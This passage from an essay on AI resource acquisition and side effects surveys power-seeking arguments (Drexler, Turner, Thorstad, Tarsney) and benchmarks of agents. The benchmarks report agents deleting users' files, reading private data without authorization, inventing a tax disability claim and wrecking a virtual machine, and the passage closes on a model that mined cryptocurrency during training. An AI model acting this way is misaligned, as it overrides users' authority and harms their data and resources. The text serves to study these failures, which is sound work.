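In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some of the indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 of these and 6 that it still paid for, at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded quality fell immediately on all 12. The largest fall, 62.3 percentage points, was in records of health advice. Some of the decline was probably a change in what doctors wrote down. But laboratory tests declined too, and the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* took this as a sign that patients really received less care.

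Practices don't seem to have put the time they saved into the indicators that still paid. According to the Jersey Evening Post, four of those six showed no clinically important change after three years. Capped payments might explain this, because a practice already near the maximum had little to gain from doing more.

Ho and colleagues also compared the effects of starting and stopping payment for 14 groups of similar indicators. After three years, the median gain from starting was 1.4 points and the median loss from stopping was 3.9. They suggest that the payments may have weakened practices' internal motivation to maintain quality, but they caution that the records can change without any change in care.

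### What doctors have that software may lack

The scheme tied up to a quarter of doctors' income to its targets, but the care it didn't reward suffered only a little. Doctors' professional values are probably part of the reason. The doctor who called the unpaid indicators a motley collection judged the paid ones by whether he would want them done for himself or a relative, and he gave unrecorded advice because he thought it was useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus. An AI system has values like these only if its training supplied them.

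Doctors also stop near a cap because further effort is unpleasant or takes time they would rather spend on other things. When results are uncertain, the model of Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández predicts that cautious practices will aim slightly above the threshold. Like the broom, these practices do extra work to be more certain of success, but their doctors stop after a few additional patients because of the effort involved.

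Shortages take a different form in software. A doctor who spends an hour on paid checks has an hour less for other work, whereas a program can often run a second copy on an idle computer. But a program that runs out of spare capacity may also be able to use somebody else's computers without permission, while a practice short of nurses can't use a neighbouring practice's nurses without hiring them.

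## Specialised services and everyday requests

Most requests to software involve no shortage like the one that family doctors faced. When somebody pastes a Polish letter into a translation program, a computer works for a second or two to produce the English text, and nothing else that anybody cares about changes. Drexler bases a general argument on services like this one. He thinks that nearly all practical tasks "are (or can be)" limited in scope and duration, however intelligent the systems that do them become.

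He starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a brilliant machine could have paperclips as its only goal, but it also implies that the machine's only goal could be to translate the sentence in front of it. Instrumental convergence applies little to a machine like that, because survival, better technology and more resources help with goals that concern the future, and a translator finishes the sentence before any of them could help. Pursuing them would only make the service slower and more expensive.

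### Translation and protein structures

A translation system uses the text, a little processor time and the memory that holds its model. It may also need broad knowledge. Drexler expects the best translation to draw on sport, technical subjects and human motives, and Google's 2016 system was already trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. But even with broad knowledge, the system can only turn one string of characters into another unless somebody connects it to a browser or a bank account.

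With ten times as much computing, an AI translating a letter might write several drafts and choose the best, or compare a doubtful idiom with more examples. Beyond that, the reader would stop noticing any difference, because the letter has a limited number of sentences, each with a limited number of good translations.

Protein structure prediction is a harder job of the same kind. The user supplies a sequence of amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain, and the program estimates where each atom sits once the chain has folded. This takes minutes or hours on a fast processor, and usually a database of related sequences for comparison. The program's reach is as narrow as the translator's, since it writes a file of coordinates and a biologist decides what to do with them.

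Extra computing is worth more for predicting a protein's shape, because the protein has a real shape and the estimate can be wrong. The program can make several predictions and keep the one it rates as most reliable. The gains stop once the estimate is as good as a laboratory measurement. They may stop earlier if the database contains few related proteins, since more processors don't supply the missing data.

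An agent with access to a laboratory, a budget for experiments and an order to find the shape "as accurately as possible" could use up staff time and equipment that other researchers need. The prediction service is harmless partly because its job has an end, and partly because nobody has given it access to a laboratory.

The wording of the order matters too. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. An order to find a good move within a minute couldn't justify that.

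### Making waste expensive

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harder optimisation made omissions from the recommender's objective more harmful. Drexler argues that harder optimisation can make omissions less harmful if the objective is bounded and also penalises resource use and effects outside the task. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because making room for them would slow it down. Likewise, developers who optimise a translator for quality and low resource use have no reason to keep an ability to plan vehicle routes, because it would take up capacity without improving translations.

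To get a leaner system, developers can also set the price of computing in this calculation well above the electricity bill. Working out a harmful plan takes computing, so a system with little to spare may never form one. This protects people against harms the developers never thought of, which a list of forbidden actions can't do.

Drexler doesn't claim that every commercial service is like translation. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training goals included making conversations last as long as possible. That objective is open-ended and competes for time that users need for other things. He also imagines a system with full internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Either system could be a commercial product. He leaves open how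 many other tasks naturally resemble translation, so his claim about practical tasks depends heavily on the words "or can be". Developers can give almost any job a finishing point, but they may earn more by leaving it out.

### One model for many jobs

Drexler pictured a large collection of specialised systems, some of which would develop new ones on request. Language models instead became a single general technology that translated, summarised, answered medical questions and wrote code, as he acknowledged after GPT-4 appeared. He thought his account of services still held up well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and prompts, and general ability makes this easier.

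The change weakens the comparison with the race car, because a general model that translates letters can also plan a route, and nobody has removed that ability to save memory. The model keeps to translating the letter because of its training, prompt and tools, and any user can change the prompt and tools in a minute. He conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less necessary. He also noted that the same model can act as a system with a small job or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the request.

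### How many goals are dangerous

In an older forum debate about Omohundro's drives, a sceptic argued that programmers would have to build in a tendency to seek resources and would have no reason to do so. Another participant replied that nobody has to build it in, because it follows from having a goal and needing the means to reach it. They added that a goal hard enough to need a powerful mind will probably also need plenty of material resources.

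Translation, theorem proving and protein prediction are exceptions, and people pay for a lot of this work. But the reply was about every goal a mind could have, and countless possible goals concern how the physical world is arranged. The sceptic considered that range largely irrelevant because people will choose what their machines are for. This answer works only if the machines end up with the goals people choose.

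Both sides may therefore be counting correctly. "Place this strawberry on a plate" takes a strawberry, a robot arm and very little energy. It is about as safe as a job can be for an arm whose program ends when the gripper opens. It might end badly as the sole final goal of a powerful planner, which could find endless ways to guard the plate, as in the cauldron problem. Someone counting the jobs people hand out would mostly find cases like the first, while someone counting the goals a maximiser might have would find many like the second.

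Alexander Turner and colleagues did this kind of counting mathematically in 2021, and Thorstad examines their argument in detail. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They keep the list of rewards fixed but shuffle which state gets which reward, then count how often each choice is best. If one choice leaves open every option that another does, and more, it is best at least as often.

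In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other four, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad asks what happens if designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would then go off to count sheep, and the danger would have an easy fix. This may seem absurd, since one way of counting sheep is much like another and a sensible agent would value them all about equally. But if so, the number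 of states isn't a good guide to what agents would do in the original case either.

He also objects that we can learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would make an even larger share of the shuffles criminal. But this doesn't make him more likely to harm her, because he didn't draw his values at random. An AI doesn't either, since it gets its values from training, and he thinks a superintelligent system wouldn't need perfect training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His objection defeats the counting argument, but much still depends on how well training works.

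### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

Thorstad thinks discussions of instrumental convergence conflate three claims of very different strength. He splits Bostrom's thesis into *goal realization*, the claim that things like power would help with a wide range of goals, and *goal pursuit*, the claim that many agents would be likely to seek such things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* adds that the agents would seek so much power, or so much of something like it, that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only this claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and evidence that power is useful doesn't establish it.

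The agent booking a flight to Lisbon shows the difference between goal realization and goal pursuit. More money would help it find a seat, so goal realization holds. It might search for a discount code, which is goal pursuit on a small scale. Emptying the sister's account would be a much bigger step, and taking over the airline would be bigger still. Similarly, few people rob banks, and hardly any try to rule the world, partly because most wouldn't enjoy it.

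Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal by most definitions, but it isn't a threat to anyone. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be threatening. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, it may give this harm a reasonable weight, but it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. A bounded task makes swamping less likely because a finished translation has limited value. It doesn't prevent underweighting, because an agent that gives no weight to people has reason to disempower them for even a tiny gain.

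Russell imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system thinks up millions of untested compounds and, within weeks, gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials of the compounds. This is an extreme case of resource competition, since the system uses bodies that people need for themselves. The goal sounds bounded because a cure would complete it, but "as quickly as possible" is open-ended, since each additional test subject might bring the cure a little sooner.

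Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, neither of which his request had mentioned. Like Barnett, he takes this as evidence that language models can fill in values that a request leaves out.

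The test is limited because his second question named the harm, and almost any model would recognise that giving people tumours is wrong. In a real project, the harm may be less obvious, and perhaps nobody will ask about it. A model that would never infect anyone might still reserve every sequencing machine in a hospital for a month because its instructions didn't mention the patients waiting for a diagnosis.

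A model's behaviour can also differ from what it says about its values. An example from the forum debate is a program that calculates the path of a tennis ball perfectly but swings the racket out of the way because somebody got one instruction wrong. Likewise, a language model can describe the decent thing to do in one conversation, then choose its steps in a long job by whatever its training rewarded. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

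One of Drexler's proposals partly avoids this problem. He suggested training models on news, fiction, law and advice columns to predict which actions people would approve of, then using those predictions to check other systems' plans. The checking model only has to give accurate answers, and a separate mechanism can block any plan it marks as unacceptable. In his later review, he thought language models had already made such predictions available, and he pointed out that most AI nightmares involve felonies, so consulting the law would help. But the checker can judge only the plans it sees. He also expected approval to be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars but perhaps impossible for tasks with broad effects on society.

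### When the prize is large enough

Tarsney agrees that power is useful for most goals, and he examines when this predicts what an agent will do. Often it doesn't, because nobody can tell which of two options gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

His proof uses a choice between two options, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the others at about 8.3% each. An agent satisfied with every outcome but one should take the first option, which guarantees it a satisfactory outcome, because the second leaves an 8.3% risk of the bad one. An agent satisfied with only one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

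| Agent | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine good outcomes) | 100% | 91.7% |
| Hard to please (one good outcome) | 11.1% | 25% |

Everyday requests are usually easy to satisfy. An agent asked to translate a letter can accept almost any state of the world in which the letter gets translated. It benefits from protection against a few failures, such as a crash or a missing file, but has little use for the power to bring about one rare outcome. The goal of making a particular company dominate its market is much harder to satisfy.

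Ranking options is no longer difficult at the top of the scale. In Tarsney's model, *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future systems have a good chance of getting such power, we can predict that most of them will be tempted by it, even if we know nothing about their goals. Tarsney expects the prediction to be much weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and trying to is usually dangerous.

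This result is the most serious challenge to Thorstad's comparison with people who don't rob banks. People live among police, rivals and neighbours of roughly equal ability, which may partly explain their restraint. Their restraint isn't evidence about how an agent would behave if it could take everything at little risk.

But Tarsney allows an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and for cases where seeking it has large downsides. The translator fits the first description because, like the broom that is almost certain to succeed, it has very little to gain from more power. But a system able to gain near-absolute power might face only small downsides in trying. The exception is therefore least reliable for the systems that people worry about most, though it is reliable for ordinary ones.

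His theorems also assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are drawn at random, but he doesn't claim that either is true of real AI. For example, an agent's aversion to seeking power could outweigh the usefulness of having it. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from others. If five friends order a pizza and each is happy to accept anyone's suggestion, all five have absolute power over the toppings. People come into conflict when they want different things and won't defer to one another, as when two users share an overloaded server.

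### A billion small jobs

A single translation may use too little electricity and water to affect anything else, but many translations together can use enough to matter. Suppose each one uses a watt-hour of electricity and a millilitre of cooling water, in a region whose power stations have 50 megawatts to spare. A million translations a day would need about 0.04 megawatts and one cubic metre of water, which nobody would notice. A billion a day would need about 42 megawatts and a thousand cubic metres. If engineers then halve the energy needed for each translation, the price falls, and people ask for three times as many, the electricity needed rises to about 63 megawatts, more than the region can spare.

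| Translations a day | Energy for each | Average power needed | Spare supply left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 watt-hour | 0.04 MW | 49.96 MW |
| 1 billion | 1 watt-hour | 41.7 MW | 8.3 MW |
| 3 billion | 0.5 watt-hours | 62.5 MW | None (12.5 MW short) |

In the last row, each job is smaller than in any earlier row and finishes as soon as the text is ready. A second data centre would not improve any of the translations. But no spare electricity is left, so the translations now compete with households for it. If the water needed for each translation stays the same, they also use three thousand cubic metres of water a day, which may be harmless beside a large river but a serious loss in a drought.

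Drexler's argument about efficiency therefore holds for each system's resource use but not for the total across systems. He recognised this when he looked back at his work. Developers are under pressure to make language models smaller and cheaper to run, but more capable models attract more use, so more copies run and total consumption can rise.

Drexler had already described resource acquisition as a *tropism* of the economy as a whole, a tendency that no single part needs to plan. AI systems acquire resources mostly by providing services that people pay for, and sometimes through theft or fraud. A company with more customers buys more computers. Developing the systems can use far more computing than a typical service does, but he finds that development also consists of many separate projects with their own limits. Although each project ends, nothing in this arrangement limits how many follow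 it.

He warns against treating such a tendency as the will of a superintelligent agent, and the difference matters for control. The translation programs wouldn't resist if the region refused to connect another data centre, although their owners might. But a stricter limit on each translation would achieve little, because each is already tiny. The region would have to limit the total, for instance by capping the data centre's grid connection or letting the price of electricity rise until demand fell. Households would pay the higher price too, and the poorest would probably cut back first, even if they needed the electricity for heating and the data centre was translating advertisements.

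## Controllers and computer-use agents tested with something left out

Researchers have also built software, deliberately left something out of its objective, and measured what happened to the thing they left out. In the earlier experiments, they trained small programs to control a simulation. In more recent ones, they give everyday tasks to language models that can operate a computer.

### Nine faulty scores for four simulations

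Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. In simulation, the controllers drove a few cars among human drivers, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew the plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each task, the researchers wrote a true score and at least one faulty version, with nine faulty versions in all. They trained each controller on a faulty score, then graded it by the true one.

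They repeated the training with larger and larger neural networks. The largest had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | What was wrong with the score | Did the true score fall as controllers grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
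| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth flying | No |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting in place of points | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

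The true score fell in five cases and held up in four. One of the sudden falls happened on a motorway that cars join from a side road. The controller was supposed to keep commutes short, but its score measured average speed. Small controllers let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before the junction and left it there. The far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed went up. Average commuting time also went up, because the people in the stopped car never arrived. The drivers were competing for road space, and the larger controllers raised their score by keeping some of them off the motorway.

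Larger glucose controllers lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin and so more of the patient's money. Pan and colleagues put an emergency hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger controller's treatment was more expensive overall. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the patient, because someone who struggles to afford insulin would be worse off, but someone with generous insurance might prefer the larger controller.

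In the epidemic test, larger controllers tightened the rules earlier, before hospitals began to fill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true score fell because it also counted political cost. The public may resent strict rules when it sees few signs of infection, so if public patience counts as a resource, the controllers were using it up.

*Riverraid* shows how a badly chosen score can turn out to be harmless. The controllers earned nothing for points and were rewarded for staying alive without shooting. Larger controllers did shoot less, but they also flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Survival and points were complements, like a blood pressure check and a question about alcohol at the same appointment. (Some controllers found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game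 ran on, which is a very safe way to fly.)

Four of the nine scores gave something too little weight, and only one of these led to a fall in the true score. The other five replaced something, dropped it or measured it in only one place, and four of these led to a fall. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that including a value can help even if it is done inaccurately, as a slight concern for the neighbouring region did in the Bit Universe. This protection is incomplete, because the *Riverraid* score that gave smooth flying too little weight also failed when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead of the size of the network. The true score rose at first and then declined, as the recommender's utility did.

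A sudden fall makes it harder to follow Neth's advice to stop once things get worse, because replacing a controller with a slightly larger one could turn good results into bad ones in a single upgrade. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted controller. Every detector whose results they list did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of the faulty scores.

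All these objectives were open-ended, since average speed can always be a little higher and blood sugar a little safer. The experiments therefore support Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning for the kind of objective it was meant to cover. They don't show how a large controller would have behaved if it had only needed to keep traffic above 80 kilometres an hour.

### Green cells in the way

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test that comes closer to incidental damage. The test is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. In some tasks it earns points for making grey cells in marked places, and in another for removing red ones. The grid also contains patterns of green cells, which don't affect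 the agent's points.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on four of these tasks with and without an impact penalty. Their penalty doesn't mention green cells. It relies on a second goal that has nothing to do with the task. A network learns to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number, and a second network learns to estimate how much of that number the agent could collect from any position. The agent then learns from

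R(s, a) − λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|,

where R is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, Q is the estimate for the second goal, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action incurs a penalty if it makes the second goal either easier or harder to achieve than doing nothing would. Turner and colleagues expected that wrecking things would usually change what an agent could achieve later, whatever its goal, so that one arbitrary goal might be enough to discourage it.

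They measured damage by comparing where the green cells were at the end of a game with where they would have been if the agent hadn't interfered.

| Task | Damage with the penalty, as a share of damage without it | Effect on the task score |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
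| Make grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

This is good evidence that the damage was incidental. If destroying green cells had helped the agents earn points, agents that destroyed fewer should have earned less, and on three of the four tasks they didn't. The third task may be a partial exception. The careful agents there took about 780 steps to finish a game, compared with 472 for the others, so walking through the green cells probably saved time.

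Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects always lowers the task score. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of a perfect player but not necessarily of agents that are still learning. They suspect the penalty happened to make the game easier to learn. They also point out that the penalty affects only what an agent has learned by the end, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

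Agents under a cruder penalty, which took away points for every cell that differed from its starting state, usually did less damage but also scored less. In the version where yellow cells kept appearing, they wandered about and usually scored nothing, perhaps because the grid kept changing no matter what they did. The NeurIPS referee who worried about a robot forced to prune a growing tree was describing much the same problem.

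The strength of the main penalty also mattered. With λ at 0.1 the agents worked well, at 0.5 they became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. They didn't leap from inaction to a drastic plan, as Armstrong and Levinstein had feared they might, but the game offers almost no drastic actions.

### Agents that carry on regardless

A controller has to learn each simulation from scratch, but a tester can give a language-model agent a job in a sentence. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 jobs for agents that read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard of a virtual computer. They named the collection BLIND-ACT after blind goal-directedness, their term for a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is safe or possible.

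Thirty of the jobs look harmless until the agent sees the details. One asks it to copy a text file into a comment on somebody's post, and the file contains a death threat. Another thirty leave out something important. For example, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and an agent that picks one by its name can delete all the files. The last thirty are contradictory or impossible, such as setting aside 20,000 gigabytes as extra memory on a disk that holds 54.

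The test covered nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were leading models in 2025. On average, they showed an intention to do the harmful or senseless thing in 80.8% of the jobs and carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 95.5%. Two small models did the harmful or senseless thing in only about a fifth of the jobs, mainly because they were bad at using the computer.

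Another language model, o4-mini, judged the results. It read each agent's reasoning and actions, along with a note on what could go wrong in that job. Three of the researchers labelled 48 runs by hand and agreed with o4-mini 94% of the time. All 48 came from one model, GPT-4.1, so the check is weaker evidence of how well o4-mini judged the other models.

Telling the agent to consider safety, privacy and feasibility and to reflect before each step cut the rate of bad intentions from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. Most of the other models improved less. Sometimes an agent reached the right conclusion but did not act on it. In one task, the user wants to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them. o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but typed the insecure command anyway.

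Most of the harm was incidental, since posting a threat or emptying a folder gave the agent nothing it needed for another part of the job. On a tax form, however, some agents claimed a disability the user had never mentioned in order to reduce the tax. That is resource competition, because whatever the user saves comes out of public money, and making a tax bill as small as possible is an open-ended objective.

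The impossible jobs show what can happen when an agent can't reach a task's finishing point, as with the Lisbon request on a day when no fare is cheap enough. After the ordinary disk tool failed, some agents looking for disk space turned to more powerful commands and damaged the virtual computer so badly that it would no longer start, which gained them no space.

### Ordinary requests and what agents added to them

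Requests for 20,000 gigabytes of extra memory are rare. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond a reasonable request. In the opening example, a user asks which emails she could delete or archive, and the agent deletes some of them while preparing the list. She loses only a few promotional emails, but she hadn't asked the agent to delete anything.

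For each case they wrote down the instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions the user hadn't authorised. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each did every task with low and high reasoning in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

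The agents took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the runs. Across combinations of model, reasoning and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. In most runs with an unauthorised action, the agent also finished the job, so a test that only checked for completion would have passed it. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs using records of what had changed on the machine, and a person who checked 100 of the runs agreed with 97 of its verdicts on unauthorised actions.

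Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action would either cause a direct safety or privacy harm or cause none. The rate was 17.9% when the action would cause harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when they faced a malicious message meant to mislead them, perhaps because developers have trained them to watch for attacks.

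In one of Gemini's runs, the user wanted this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the programs running on the machine, searched folders outside its workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps without an answer. With high reasoning effort, 22% of this model's runs reached the limit of 35 steps.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and careful agents may just be more likely to ask. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference between products running the same model. On 500 programming and clean-up jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 27.7% of the time in Claude Code, but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also finished slightly more of the jobs, although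 its figures exclude runs that timed out.

In one of these jobs, the user asks for a folder to be tidied. It contains two rubbish files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code deleted all five. Three of the four products that Qu and colleagues tested destroyed the backup. This is incidental damage, since nobody needed the few bytes it freed. The researchers used fixed rules, rather than a model, to judge which runs had gone too far. In a sample of 50 that a person checked, the rules missed no real case, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms.

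### A test rate is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority on one of them. Every task is based on a case in which some agent had already gone wrong, and each contains a pressure that might make another agent do the same. Shayegani and colleagues refined their 90 jobs through trial runs until the jobs reliably produced the behaviour they wanted to study. *SNARE* (2026) goes further and adapts its scenarios to elicit overstepping.

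In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use 648 tasks that can each be finished properly with some effort, but also offer a tempting shortcut that the user hasn't authorised. An automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took such a shortcut. They call the result a stress test and say it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

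Converting a test rate into an everyday rate requires knowing how often ordinary jobs contain a similar opportunity to overstep, and none of these studies supplies that figure. If it were one job in fifty, a number invented here for illustration, agents that overstep in 19.2% of such cases would do so in about four jobs out of a thousand. Someone who delegates fifty jobs a day would run into this about once a week.

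The tests can also miss harm. They mostly check for actions that somebody thought of beforehand, so an agent that does harm in a new way may pass. The tasks are also short. Zhang and colleagues gave each run five minutes, and a job that lasts all night has many more chances to go wrong.

### Telling the agent what to leave alone

A user could try to prevent all this by stating what the agent may do. Qu and colleagues tested the idea with 76 pairs of jobs that were identical except for a paragraph setting out what the user consented to. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. They regard this as a problem for test designers, because an agent that has read the boundaries doesn't have to work them out. It is mostly good news for users, since it suggests they can reduce overstepping by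 stating the boundaries. However, the jobs were hand-picked, and in a larger set that varied many other features of each job, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

The wording of a request can also affect how far an agent goes beyond it. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models requests about private matters such as bank accounts and medical records, each worded precisely, moderately or vaguely. "Check my balance" needs one lookup, but an agent might also fetch the user's transactions and card details. The models called almost no unnecessary tools when the wording was precise, but 2.7 times as many tools as the request needed when it was vague. A program could measure this without a judge by comparing the tools called with a list of those required. The researchers acknowledge that people who ask vaguely may sometimes want the extra information.

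General advice is less dependable. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a set of rules, such as inspecting the relevant files before changing anything. The average rate of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in one harness and from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. It fell to 6.1% and 12.3% when a second model picked a few rules and narrow tools to suit each job, such as a tool that can edit only a single function. Even then, agents in the second harness sometimes used the general tools that were still available instead of the narrow ones.

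This seems to conflict with BLIND-ACT, where general advice made a large difference to two of the models. The dangers there were perhaps easier to see once an agent looked for them. Posting a death threat is obviously wrong, but an agent can't easily tell from general advice which of a project's files its user wants left alone.

### Damage more often than competition

Do and colleagues scored damage and resource use separately in the same programming tests, so the two can be compared. An agent used excessive resources if, for example, it ran an endless loop, created enormous files or kept repeating a command that had already failed. The table gives their results for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a percentage of runs.

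| Job | Excessive resource use | Unnecessary changes to the system | Unrequested new files | Other files altered | Files wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.0 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Moving and deleting files | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Running and testing code | 19.0 | 28.0 | 79.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

In every row, the agent made unnecessary changes to the system more often than it used excessive resources. Most of the unrequested files were test scripts and drafts, which are more clutter than damage. When writing code, however, eight of the nine other combinations of model and harness used excessive resources more often than they made unnecessary changes to the system. The gap was widest for GPT-5 in a harness called Agno, at 35% compared with 1%. But in at least eight of the same nine combinations, unrequested changes to existing code or its written descriptions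 were more common than excessive resource use.

Even excessive use isn't necessarily resource competition. Repeating a failed command doesn't help finish the job, and it takes nothing from anybody if the machine would otherwise be idle. So competition in the strict sense was probably rarer than it appears from the first column.

Reading private data is harder to classify. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, an agent has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact details it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The agent doesn't use up the messages by reading them, but it benefits from them at the expense of their confidentiality. In this respect the harm resembles competition, because an agent that is better at using information has more reason to collect it.

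Unauthorised access to data was by far the most common kind of overstepping in Cao and colleagues' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 54% of the tasks, while no other kind appeared in more than about 20%. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one model finished 86% of the tasks without it. More capable models tended to overstep more. Those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs, while the three Llama models, which completed far fewer, did so in less than 17%. Capability doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the largest Qwen model overstepped less than any of the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between finishing tasks and overstepping, but all four of their models finished most of the tasks.

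If private data is set aside, the language-model agents mostly did incidental damage during bounded tasks, while the clearest cases of competition came from Pan and colleagues' controllers, which had open-ended scores. This is roughly what one would expect from Drexler's argument, but the design of the tests may also contribute to the pattern. Researchers usually put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer, and score what it does there. None of these benchmarks measures whether somebody else's work lost resources it needed. An agent that starts ten thousand searches in an otherwise empty sandbox is only using capacity that nothing else needs. To find out whether it would compete, a tester would have to run another job, such as payroll, on the same machine and check whether that job finished.

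## Software agents that used other people's computers during bounded jobs

*Let It Flow* (2025), by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes a conflict of this kind that the team found by accident. The paper introduces ROME, an open-source language model that writes software and operates other computer tools. During training, ROME used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which left less computing power for the training itself.

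### Mining during programming jobs

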